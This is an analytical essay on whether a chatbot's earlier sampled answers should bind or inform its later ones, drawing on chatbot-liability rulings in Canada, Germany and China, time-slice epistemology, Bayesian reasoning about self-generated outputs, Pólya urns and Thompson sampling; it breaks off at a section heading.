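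Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt booked a flight out, booked a flight home five days later, and applied for the reduction the day after that. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the parties could not agree on a refund.

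Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to suggest that the chatbot was, in his words, a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just a part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

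The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that they reasonably relied on the statement, and that they lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had proven all of this. He awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and tribunal fees.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline to a doxastic commitment, answerable for the accuracy of a claim, and did not find that the chatbot had made a promise, which would have been a practical commitment. The difference hardly mattered to Moffatt, because Rivers measured the damages by the gap between the fares Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fares, which is roughly what the airline would have refunded if it had honoured the chatbot's answer. It could matter a great deal to the customer who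 reads "refundable". If she learns the truth before she has given anything up, she has no loss to claim for misrepresentation, but a promise to refund would still be worth the whole fare.

The decision is limited evidence about language models. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the answer may have come from a script. The airline also invoked its tariff without submitting the relevant part. Nobody in the case argued that the words were less the airline's own because a random process had produced them.

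### A defence based on probability

Aesthetify, a German company offering beauty treatments, did make that argument when the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued it. The company's two managing directors appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In April 2025, someone asked the AI chatbot on its website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the chatbot said they were. In reply to two further questions, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine and specialists in aesthetic treatments. Neither man had completed specialist training, and the last two titles don't exist.

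The company told the Higher Regional Court of Hamm that the chatbot worked autonomously, using statistical probabilities, so no human had decided what it said. The company said it could not tell whether the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination had caused the false answers. It also said that the chatbot had learned only from the company's own texts, which contained no such error.

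In its judgment of 12 May 2026, the court assumed for the sake of argument that this description was correct and still ruled against the company. It accepted that no human decision lay behind the individual answer. But the company and the contractor that built the chatbot had decided to use it on the website in that configuration. The company also had enough control over the chatbot, as it showed after the complaint by adding an instruction to the prompt and a filter for the German word for "specialist". According to the law firm Härting, the result is that a company using a chatbot must treat its answers as the company's own conduct.

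An earlier case before the Federal Court of Justice involved a program that assembled contracts from blocks of text people had written in advance. The judges compared the chatbot with that program. They acknowledged that the chatbot might work differently, but treated the two alike because both produced text without a human decision in the individual case. This is close to a legal version of the temperature-zero test, since removing chance from the process does not change whose statement the output is.

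The court ordered the company to stop describing its directors as specialists, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation, and to pay the association 260 euros in costs. Unlike Moffatt, the association didn't have to show that anyone had lost money. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final as of June 2026, and the company may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) presents the judgment, alongside the Canadian decision, as a sign that judges will treat chatbot statements like any other content on a company's site.

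Two weeks later, a regional court in Munich applied similar reasoning to a company's generated statements about other businesses (LG München I, 2026). Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. The publishers said the system had mixed them up with other firms. Google replied that it only displayed other people's information automatically and did not adopt it as its own, and that the text no longer appeared because machine learning had since revised it. The court attributed the summaries to Google and granted most of the requested preliminary injunction.

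Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the court also rejected the defence that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check for themselves. Commenting on the case, the Prindle Institute (2026) argues that a friend who told you something false still owes you an apology, even after reminding you that anyone might be wrong. An airline that prints "answers may contain errors" under its chat window is making the same excuse.

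American courts have more to decide. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a company's claim against Google for more than $100 million over a statement that Google's tool allegedly fabricated. A federal court sent the case back to the Minnesota state courts in January 2026. American defamation law makes the defendant's state of mind part of the test. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may look for fault in how the company designed, trained or deployed the model, or in its failure to correct reported false statements. On that approach, a probability of 0.4 would be good evidence of how careless the airline had been, but it would have no bearing on what the model meant.

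### A promise that bound nobody

The Hangzhou Internet Court reached a different result in January 2026, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. A user had asked a chatbot about a Chinese university, and it described a campus that does not exist. When he objected, it repeated the claim, promised him 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the same court. He sued for 9,999 yuan, City News Service reports, and lost.

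The court held that an AI system has no legal status of its own and so cannot make a binding expression of intent. It also found that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on the company's behalf, so the promise was not binding. The court judged the false information separately, under rules that require fault and actual harm, and found that it had not affected any later decision the user made. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, says that the judgment is final and that under it an AI system cannot act as a company's agent or representative.

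The Chinese decision counts against the idea that every sampled output commits the model's deployer, but it conflicts with the Canadian decision less than it first appears to. Neither decision treats the chatbot as the party that owes compensation, and both make compensation for a false statement depend on harm. Moffatt could show a loss, while the Chinese user could not. The promises also differ. An airline's assistant exists to answer questions about the airline's fares, and customers have good reason to think the airline stands behind the answers. A general chatbot that offers money for its own mistakes is offering something its developer did not deploy it to arrange.

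In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which contains a rule for telling these situations apart. The Model Law is a template that states can enact, and UNCITRAL (2025) published it with an official guide. It covers automated systems used to form or perform contracts, whether deterministic or not. Under article 7, the parties may agree on a procedure for deciding whose action an output is. If they haven't, it is the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide describes this as the person with the strongest link to the action, and lists relevant factors, including who deployed the system, who controlled its operation and who benefited. That person need not have known what the system did, and can't escape attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

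Attribution establishes whose statement the output is, while the consequences depend on other law. The airline may still have a claim against the company that supplied the model. The drafters avoided calling an automated system's output a "decision" so as not to imply that the system has a will of its own.

Under Article 8, which states may leave out, a customer may not rely on an output if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. An airline whose assistant says "refundable" to forty customers in a hundred could easily have discovered this by testing, so Article 8 does not protect it. If the probability were one in ten thousand, the airline might persuade a court that it could not have expected the answer. The customer could still rely on it, because refundable tickets are ordinary and she can't see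 how rare the reply was. The recipient of the 100,000 yuan promise, however, could hardly have thought that the developer expected it.

Companies that deal with each other can settle such questions in advance by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted standard terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute had not adopted the terms as of the draft of 28 May 2026. The terms do not cover the customer with the plane ticket.

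### What the assistant should say next

Suppose the airline accepts all this and is ready to compensate anyone who loses money because its assistant said "refundable". When the customer returns ten minutes later, the assistant still has to repeat the answer, correct it or pass her to a member of staff. An early correction may prevent both her loss and a claim against the airline. But a company worried about admitting fault might instruct its assistant never to concede a mistake, and it would be just as liable.

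The Hamm case shows how much a deployer's duty can differ from what makes a good next answer. The company's filter suppresses the word "specialist" in the chatbot's replies, which keeps the false claim from appearing again but would also seem to block a true answer about the employed doctors whose specialist qualifications the company had advertised. The filter also does not help a patient who has already read that Dr. Rick is a surgeon and comes back to ask about an appointment.

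In the Hangzhou case, the developer owed nothing, but the chatbot still should not have kept insisting that the campus existed. According to City News Service, it stopped only when the user produced official admissions documents. By then its earlier answer was part of the conversation, and it had no better grounds than that answer for saying the campus existed.

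## The view that a past output is evidence to weigh, not a commitment to keep

On the evidence view, a model should give its earlier answer the weight of the information it carries, whether that is a great deal or none, and has no further obligation to stand by it. If the Hangzhou chatbot had consulted a map of the university before it first said that the campus existed, that answer would have been a fair reason to keep saying so, even after the map had dropped out of the conversation. An answer produced with nothing to go on would have given it no such reason. The view concerns only what a model should believe and say next, so the airline may still owe the customer money for what its assistant told her.

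Bayes' rule puts a number on the weight. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and an answer changes them as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(answer | claim true) / P(answer | claim false)

Suppose the assistant's context does not contain the fare conditions. The program's draw depends only on the context, so the probability of drawing "refundable" was 0.4 whether or not the conditions allowed refunds. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.4, or 1, so for a model that still has the same context, having said "refundable" does not change the odds that the ticket is refundable.

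### Reasoning from present evidence

The closest view in philosophy is time-slice rationality, the thesis that what people ought to believe depends only on their present state of mind. Hedden builds it from two claims in *Time-Slice Rationality*. The first, Synchronicity, is that what you ought to believe now does not directly depend on what you believed at other times. The second, Impartiality, is that your opinions at other times count for you in the same way as other people's opinions. Sarah Moss has defended a closely related position called time-slice epistemology.

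Hedden considers Fickle Frank, a physicist who switches to a different interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. Hedden explains Frank's fault without a special rule about staying consistent with oneself. He holds that a body of evidence supports only one set of credences, and Frank's evidence is the same all day, so for most of the day Frank's credences don't fit his evidence. Physicists at a conference may hold just as many different views without any fault, because their evidence differs.

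An assistant that answers "refundable" and ten minutes later "not refundable" may not have changed its belief, though it looks a lot like Frank. If its evidence supported a credence of 0.4 the whole time, and it had that credence the whole time, its mistake was to state both answers flatly when it should have expressed doubt.

Hedden also argues from puzzles about personal identity, and this argument applies easily to language models. In one puzzle, a machine scans a traveller in New York, destroys her body and builds exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the traveller, but we can work out what each copy should believe just from the evidence it has. An airline's software can likewise copy a conversation into two branches, or hand it to a different model halfway through. Which entity made the earlier statement affects who is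 answerable for it, but not what the assistant should now believe about the ticket.

An old opinion can still count as evidence, as a colleague's opinion does. Hedden proposes that you defer to experts, where an expert is someone who has strictly more evidence than you and evaluates it rationally. If you are certain that an expert has credence n in a claim, your credence should be n too. Your past self can be an expert if you have since forgotten something. Under this rule, the assistant would match the credence it had in an earlier turn if it was better informed then. But a single sampled answer is a poor guide to that credence, since the assistant could have sampled "refundable" with a probability of 0.4 or 0.99.

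### Beliefs whose grounds are gone

Epistemic conservatives think that merely believing something gives a person some justification for it, provided she has no grounds for doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* calls this position doxastic conservatism.

Much of conservatism's appeal comes from how it handles memory. Gilbert Harman pointed out in *Change in View* (1986) that people rarely keep track of their reasons for what they believe. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia have forgotten where they learned it, and if they gave up every belief they couldn't give grounds for, they would have few left. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* lists this as the problem of forgotten evidence. McCain sees it as a point in favour of conservatism that the view makes sense of our intuition that such beliefs are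 justified.

Time-slice theorists reply that what a person has forgotten should not constrain her. Schwarz gives the example of someone who learned yesterday that yew berries are poisonous and has since forgotten it. It would be odd to demand that her beliefs today fit the lost information. Hedden calls forgetting unfortunate but not irrational, even when a bias caused it, unless the person has evidence about the cause. Software that summarises a long chat by keeping the assistant's answers and dropping the customer's objections introduces a bias of this kind. A model that has information about how the software writes its summaries has evidence about the cause, and should give the surviving answers less weight.

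Neither reply explains why we are right to trust our memory of Canberra. A defender of the evidence view can say that people mostly come to believe such things by reading them or hearing them from someone who knew, so finding that one has the belief is evidence that it is true.

How good a trace is depends on what else could have produced it. In a case devised by Frank Arntzenius, a coin toss decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri La through the mountains or by sea. If she comes by sea, the guardians replace her memory of the voyage with a false memory of the mountains. A traveller who crossed the mountains would have the same memory if she had come by sea, so Hedden concludes that she should be only 0.5 confident that she crossed them. In *Memory, Belief and Time*, Weatherson (2015) uses a variant of the case to argue that people sometimes retain a fact about the past as evidence in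 its own right, so they don't always have to infer the past from how things now seem.

A language model that rereads a conversation is in much the same position as this traveller, because the word "refundable" looks the same whether the model sampled it after reading the customer's booking or without any evidence. Weatherson may be right about people, but a model whose earlier reasoning is gone can retain a fact about the past only in the text.

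Conservatism also supports repeating "refundable" less than it seems to. It justifies keeping existing beliefs, but a word sampled with probability 0.4 doesn't necessarily express a belief. It also applies only when there are no grounds for doubt, and a model has such grounds if it can reread the conversation and find that it gives the opposite answer a probability of 0.6.

### Reading the credence instead of the sample

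If the sample is not the model's belief, the evidence view needs some other way of saying what the model believes. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose to read a model's credence from its token probabilities. They take the question "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, such as "yes" and "sure", and do the same for the replies that dissent. Then

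credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

The formula ignores replies that neither assent to the claim nor deny it. Suppose the airline's model gives a total probability of 0.30 to replies that assent to "the ticket is refundable", 0.45 to replies that deny it, and 0.25 to advice to phone the airline. Its credence in the claim is 0.30/0.75, or 0.40. This credence exists before the program samples a reply, so it is the same whether the run ends in "yes" or "no".

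Hofweber and colleagues doubt that a model trained only to continue text has beliefs, but think that further training that rewards truthful answers can change this. They note that the method captures only what the model reveals when asked, so it would fail for a model able to lie. The credences it finds may also be incoherent. For example, a model might have a credence of 0.40 in "refundable" and 0.75 in "not refundable". Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained for truthfulness should avoid this, because whenever credences break the rules of probability, some other set is closer to the truth whatever the facts are.

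Hofweber and colleagues think that norms for changing one's beliefs over time, such as Bayesian updating, do not yet apply to many present models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. Norms of coherence at a single time apply however the model reached its state. This suits the evidence view insofar as it frees the model from any duty to be faithful to its past. But the view also requires the model to weigh evidence, which makes no sense if it has none. An assistant that can look up a booking does have something that serves as evidence. The belief changes that Hofweber and colleagues discuss are mostly ones that developers make from outside, by retraining or editing the model.

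The proposal also doesn't show whether the model had a reason to change its credence. Once the assistant has said "refundable", the word is in its context, and the same measurement might now give 0.70. Under the formula, that would be the model's new credence.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows when such a change is a mistake. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and either box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not of what the expert knew.

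The model predicts the expert well. Beforehand it gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert has opened box 1, it correctly predicts the prize with certainty. Now the model has to choose for itself. It still gives each box 1/2, and the program draws box 1. Suppose the model treats this draw just as it treated the expert's choice, by conditioning on it, which means updating on it as evidence about its causes. With θ for the box that holds the prize and a for the box chosen, the calculation is

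P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

The model is now certain of the prize, and it would have been equally certain if the program had drawn box 2. The correct calculation treats the draw as an intervention, something the model set itself and which therefore reveals nothing about where the prize was. The notation for this is do(a):

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2

The two lines differ only in their last factor. By Bayes' rule, P(θ | a) depends on P(a | θ), the probability that someone who knows the prize is in box θ opens box a. Intervening removes that term because the model did not know θ when it chose. The choice was evidence about θ only through that term, so without it the choice provides no evidence about θ.

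The airline's model learned from text in which many clerks tell customers that their tickets are refundable, usually after looking at the booking. If those clerks were always right, a model that conditioned on "refundable" in its own turn as a clerk's statement would raise its probability that the ticket is refundable from 0.4 to 1, while a model that treated the word as an intervention would stay at 0.4. If the customer then replied that her confirmation email excludes refunds, either model could learn from her reply as an observation, with its full weight as evidence.

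Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambler with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model imitated the expert for twenty rounds without being told which machine was best. In one of three runs with conditioning, it played machine 3 in nineteen rounds, although that machine paid out in only five of them. In another run it mostly played machine 2, and it settled on the best machine, number 1, only in the remaining run. With intervening, which here amounts to Thompson sampling, the model played the best machine in 14 of the 15 final rounds of its three runs.

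Three runs are weak evidence by themselves, but the probabilities explain why the first model still favored machine 3 after losing. Each time it chose machine 3, conditioning on that choice multiplied the odds that machine 3 was best, compared with machine 1, by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A round with no payout multiplied them by 0.25/0.75, or one third. Together, these doubled the odds on machine 3 each time the model chose it and lost.

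The error shrinks when the context settles the question. If the assistant can see the clause excluding refunds and reads it correctly, its earlier word makes hardly any difference under either calculation. Ortega and colleagues expect problems where the context is ambiguous, which is also where a model is likely to split its probability 0.6 to 0.4. To fix this, they propose training a model on its own choices while scoring it on the probability it gave to what the expert would have done. This requires an expert who can respond to the model's choices, and they describe learning the same thing from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem.

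### What binding does to the noise

Suppose the customer asks ten more questions that depend on whether her ticket is refundable, such as whether she can cancel tonight and when the money would arrive. The assistant could sample a new answer about refundability each time, or it could commit to its first answer for all ten.

With independent draws, the number of answers that imply "refundable" has a mean of 10 × 0.4 = 4 and a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 1.55. With full binding, the number is 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. The mean is still 4, but the standard deviation is 10 × √(0.4 × 0.6) = 4.90.

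This makes the complaint that binding amplifies noise precise. Binding makes errors within a conversation occur together, which multiplies the variance of the number of errors per conversation by ten, the number of follow-up questions. Across all customers, 40% of answers are false with or without binding.

The two policies also differ in whether the customer can see the model's uncertainty. With independent draws, more than 99 customers in 100 would receive at least one answer of each kind among the ten, and would realise from the contradiction that the assistant didn't know. With binding, 40 in 100 would receive consistently false answers and 60 consistently true ones, and none of them could tell from the conversation which group they were in.

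### A scale between fresh draws and full binding

A model's earlier answers may also influence its later ones without determining them. The Pólya urn is a standard model of this kind of reinforcement. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely on the next draw but doesn't guarantee it. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews this process and related ones, with applications ranging from growing trees to language models.

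For the airline, let the urn start with a total weight s, of which a share p = 0.4 stands for "refundable" and the rest for "not refundable". Each answer adds a weight of 1 to its own side. After n answers, k of them "refundable", the next is "refundable" with probability

(s × p + k) / (s + n)

The number s measures how much weight the model's starting probabilities carry relative to its own past answers. If s is very large, past answers barely change the probabilities, so each answer is nearly independent of the others. As s approaches zero, the first answer determines all the later ones.

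In the long run, the share of "refundable" answers in a conversation settles on a value that varies randomly between conversations. Franchini notes that this value follows a Beta distribution, whose variance here is p(1 − p)/(s + 1). The standard deviations below describe the variation across conversations that start with the same context.

| Strength s | Chance of "refundable" right after one "refundable" | Standard deviation of the number in ten follow-ups | Standard deviation of the long-run share | Chance that two answers contradict each other |
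|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (independent draws) | 0.40 | 1.55 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 2.09 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 3.63 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Near 0 (full binding) | 1.00 | 4.90 | 0.49 | 0 |

Half the chance of a contradiction plus the variance of the long-run share always equals p(1 − p), which is 0.24 here. Reinforcement therefore shifts uncertainty without reducing the total. It moves from within a single conversation, where the customer could notice it, to the differences between conversations, which only someone who compares many transcripts would see.

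The urn's formula is also the ideal way to learn the bias of a coin that somebody else is tossing, if the starting weights match one's prior beliefs about it. Each toss gives real information about the coin. Applying the same formula to a model's own draws repeats the mistake from the prize-or-frog problem, because the model conditions on outputs that give it no new information.

Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, use this behaviour to quantify uncertainty. They consider sequences whose probability does not depend on the order of the items, as with the urn. Bruno de Finetti proved that such a sequence behaves as if a hidden quantity were drawn first and every item were then drawn independently given that quantity. Each sequence a model generates is then a simulation of one way the world might be, and the variation across sequences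 expresses the model's uncertainty. On this reading, a conversation that sticks to "refundable" coherently describes a world in which the ticket is refundable. An analyst can learn from generating a hundred such conversations and comparing them, but the customer sees only one and takes it for a description of her actual ticket. Ye and Namkoong also point out that standard language models are sensitive to order, so the urn is an idealisation. A real model may give more weight to its latest answer than to its first.

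Under the urn's rule, neither answer ever stops coming up permanently. If "not refundable" stopped appearing, its probability would fall roughly in proportion to 1/n, and the sum of those probabilities over all future answers would still be infinite, so it is certain to come up again. Franchini describes a family of rules in which an answer's probability is proportional to its accumulated weight raised to a power q, with q = 1 for the urn. With q = 2, an answer that holds 70% of the weight has an 84% chance of coming next, and one that holds 90% has almost a 99% chance. The losing answer's probability then falls roughly in proportion to 1/n², which has a finite sum, so from some point on the model gives only one of the two answers. Any q above 1 has this effect. With q below 1, the leading answer's share shrinks and the two shares even out.

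A majority can also become entrenched without becoming total. In another model that Franchini reviews, each newcomer asks three earlier ones what they chose and follows the majority with a fixed probability. If that probability is above 5/6, an even split is unstable. At 0.9, the shares settle near 85% and 15%, and early chance can decide which side gets the larger share. An assistant that consulted its own earlier answers like this could end up mostly repeating a falsehood, with an occasional contradiction that looks like a slip. Experiments are needed to find where real models fall between these cases. One example is the martingale test, which checks whether a model's predictions drift on average as it reads its own outputs.

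### When an old answer deserves weight

So far the earlier answer has carried no information that the model lacks. Now suppose the customer had uploaded her booking confirmation, the assistant read it and told her "not refundable", and the software later replaced the start of the conversation with a summary that keeps the answer but not the document. From the rest of the context, the model would give "not refundable" a credence of 0.60. Suppose also that an assistant with such a document in front of it gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever answer is right. The odds become

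(0.60 / 0.40) × (0.90 / 0.10) = 13.5

which is a credence of 0.93. The model should stand by its earlier answer, because the answer is all that remains of the document. If the answer had been "refundable", the credence in "refundable" would have risen from 0.40 to 0.86 by the same calculation. Here the evidence view agrees with the conservative and with Hedden's rule of deference, since the earlier turn had more evidence than the present one.

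The condition "whichever answer is right" matters because an assistant may often say "not refundable" even when that is false. If it says so to 90% of the customers for whom it is true and 60% of those for whom it is false, its answer multiplies the odds by only 1.5, raising the credence from 0.60 to 0.69.

If the document is still in the context, the model's earlier answer adds no further evidence. A model that reached 0.93 after reading the confirmation would count the same evidence twice if it then let its earlier answer raise its confidence to 0.99. An epistemic conservative who thinks that holding a belief itself supports that belief would have to allow some increase of this kind, unless she limits her principle to beliefs whose grounds are lost.

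Sometimes the reasoning behind a model's earlier answer is no longer in the conversation. That reasoning contained no new facts about the ticket, but working through a complicated fare table can reveal what a quick reading misses, so a model about to answer without reasoning should give weight to an earlier answer that followed careful reasoning. If the model repeats the reasoning and reaches the opposite conclusion, it shouldn't favor the newer result just because it is newer. If the two attempts are equally reliable and err independently, they cancel out and the credence returns to 0.60. In practice, a model may well misread the same table in the same way twice, so agreement between attempts is weaker evidence than it appears.

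The transcript often doesn't show which of these cases applies. Suppose the process that is right 90% of the time handles half of the conversations, and an empty draw that gives "not refundable" 60% of the time, regardless of the truth, handles the other half. The probability of getting the answer "not refundable" is then 0.75 if the booking is not refundable and 0.35 if it is, so seeing that answer raises the credence that it is true from 0.60 to 0.76. If a note showed that the assistant had read the booking before it answered, the credence would rise to 0.93 instead.

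### What the assistant should do

When the customer comes back to cancel, the airline's software can put her question to the model again in a new context that contains her booking and the fare conditions but none of the assistant's earlier answers. That way, an answer that was sampled by chance and carries no information can't influence the result. The software also has to include any information the earlier answers were based on, or the model won't have it. If the model now gives "not refundable" a probability of 0.99, the assistant should say so and openly take back what it told her before.

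If nobody can find the fare conditions, the software can sample several answers, again in separate contexts, and take the majority. If the model gives "not refundable" a probability of 0.6 and "refundable" 0.4, the majority will be "not refundable" about 75% of the time with eleven samples and about 98% of the time with 101. Sampling more answers reduces random variation but adds no information about the ticket. If the false answer had the 0.6 probability, the majority of eleven would mislead the customer about 75% of the time.

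The separate contexts are essential. Ten independent draws estimate the probability of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.15, and a hundred draws reduce that error to 0.05. Within a single conversation that behaves like an urn, even an unlimited number of answers gives an estimate only as precise as s + 1 independent draws would. With s = 1, asking a thousand times in the same chat reveals little more about the model's uncertainty than asking once in each of two separate chats.

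The assistant can also report the probability. Hofweber and colleagues measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a credence and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower scores are better. If the right probability is 0.4, reporting it gives an expected score of 0.24. Flatly stating the likelier answer gives 0.40, and flatly stating a sampled answer gives 0.48, double the score for reporting the probability.

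The comparison assumes that 0.4 is well calibrated, meaning that about 40% of tickets are refundable when the model gives that figure. An airline can check this against its bookings and correct any error before a customer sees the figure. The customer doesn't need the exact number, because if the assistant tells her that it isn't sure but the ticket probably isn't refundable, she can ask to see the fare conditions before she turns down the flexible ticket.

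## The view that an arbitrary choice should be kept once plans rest on it

On the evidence view, an earlier answer that had no information behind it deserves no weight. This works for claims about fare conditions, but an assistant also settles questions that have no wrong answer. Suppose the customer asks for an aisle seat, and 14C and 15C are both free and equally good. The assistant samples "14C", and her sister books the seat beside it to sit with her. If the assistant samples again when it issues the boarding pass and gets 15C, the sisters end up in different rows. The evidence view still gives the first draw no weight, because the draw gave no information about either seat.

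### Picking and choosing

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). As Sunstein summarises the distinction in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when their preferences determine which option they take. They pick when they are indifferent between the options and take one anyway, as a shopper does with identical cans of soup. The shopper has no reason to prefer any particular can, but has a good reason to take one, because otherwise there will be no soup.

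Picking can be rational even when a lot depends on the result. Someone facing two identical-looking doors, with a treasure behind one, does well to open either. A traveller may also pick among several decent hotels, even though an evening of comparing them would turn up reasons to prefer one.

In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from a formal lottery such as a coin toss. The choice of seat falls between the two, because a random draw decided it but nobody had agreed to hold a lottery. Stone also concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. The assistant can't justify 14C by comparing it with 15C, but once the sister has booked, keeping 14C has a justification that it lacked at the time of the draw.

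### Two exits

A robot stands in a corridor with one exit ten steps to its left and another ten steps to its right. It has no reason to prefer either, so it picks a direction at random. If it keeps going that way, it gets out in ten steps.

Now suppose it draws a new direction before every step. Let E(k) be the average number of steps it still needs when it is k steps from the middle. Each step takes it one place left or right with equal probability, so

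E(k) = 1 + ½ E(k − 1) + ½ E(k + 1), with E(10) = E(−10) = 0

The solution is E(k) = 100 − k², so from the middle the robot needs 100 steps on average, ten times as many as if it had kept its first draw. If it instead redraws before each later step with probability p, it needs (10 + 40p)/(1 − p/2) steps on average. That is about 15 steps when it redraws one time in ten, 20 at one time in five, and 40 at half the time.

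The robot can do well without a commitment. After three steps to the right, the right-hand exit is 7 steps away and the other is 13, so a robot that compared the distances at every step would also keep going. Hedden, who holds that only a person's present state of mind determines what she ought to believe, could accept the advice to keep going, because the reason for it is the robot's current position. Keeping the first draw saves the robot the comparisons. If each took as long as a step, a robot that kept checking would need about twice as long to get out.

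### Thompson sampling and deep exploration

The case is harder in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error and doesn't know which exit is right. In Thompson sampling, the program gives each hypothesis about its surroundings a probability, draws one according to those probabilities, and acts as if it were true. It then updates the probabilities on what it observes, but doesn't count its own action as evidence. Ortega and colleagues derive the method from that restriction.

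A gambler learns something from every pull of a slot machine, so drawing a new hypothesis for each pull works well. Other tasks reveal nothing until the program has taken many steps in the same direction. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes a chain of positions that extends N steps in each direction from the start, with a reward that is equally likely to be at either end. Each attempt gives the program just enough steps to reach one end. If it draws the hypothesis that the reward is on the right and keeps it for the whole attempt, it reaches the right end and learns where the reward is, even if the reward is on the left.

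If the program redraws at every step, it wanders. The tutorial gives 2^N episodes as the minimum before the first reward, which is 1,024 when N is 10. A direct count gives half that, because reaching either end settles the question, and ten random steps all go the same way in one episode out of 512. Both counts double with each step added to the chain. The tutorial also reports that in simulations where the program starts with a vaguer idea of its surroundings, redrawing at every step does less badly but still worse than keeping the draw, and the gap grows with the length of the chain.

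*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a diver who descends through a grid of N rows and N columns, moving left or right with each row. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal probability, and each move to the right on the way there subtracts 0.01/N from her reward. A diver who always does what looks best on average never visits the chest, because its expected value is zero and getting there lowers her reward. One who moves at random reaches it with probability (1/2)^N on each dive. With 50 rows, she would need about 1.1 quadrillion dives on average to reach it once.

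A third diver draws "treasure" or "bomb" before each dive and sticks to that draw until the dive ends. She draws "treasure" about half the time and heads for the chest on those dives. Osband and colleagues show that she can expect to learn the best route within 2N dives, or 100 for the same grid.

Learning programs that use neural networks show the same pattern. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, write that an agent "must also commit to this sample for several time steps". They trained a network with several output branches, each with its own estimate of how good every action is. One version picked a branch at random at the start of an episode and followed it to the end, another picked a new branch at every step, and a third took a majority vote of the branches at every step. They ran each version for 2,000 episodes with three random seeds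 on chains of different lengths, and only the version that kept one branch for the whole episode succeeded on long chains. For methods that don't direct their exploration over several steps, they give a lower bound of 99 + 2^(N−11) on the average number of episodes needed, where N is now the length of the whole chain. At a length of 22, the bound is 2,147 episodes, more than the 2,000 in each run.

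The researchers designed these problems to reward only a long series of consistent steps, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to ordinary tasks. On 49 Atari games, the program that kept one branch per episode reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than the standard method. But the standard method explores by making occasional random moves, so this result doesn't show whether keeping a branch is better than redrawing one at every step. The diver also doesn't benefit from choosing at random. If she assumed there was treasure until she had looked, she would learn the best route within N dives instead of 2N. The results support keeping a draw, but a fixed rule may be better than any draw.

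Language models can use Thompson sampling too. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) used language models to describe in words what the agent knew and didn't know, draw one hypothesis from that description, and act on it until the episode ended. In the word game Wordle, the hypothesis is a five-letter target word, which the agent enters letter by letter. An agent that drew a new word before each letter would probably enter a jumble. Their agent explored more effectively than the other language-model agents they tried, but it had difficulty with a larger task with random outcomes because the models planned badly. Arumugam and Griffiths didn't test redrawing within an episode, so their result shows that the method works with language models but not how much keeping the draw contributes. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) applies a similar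 idea to robots by drawing one wording of an instruction, which determines how the robot behaves for a whole attempt.

### Plans and the bootstrapping objection

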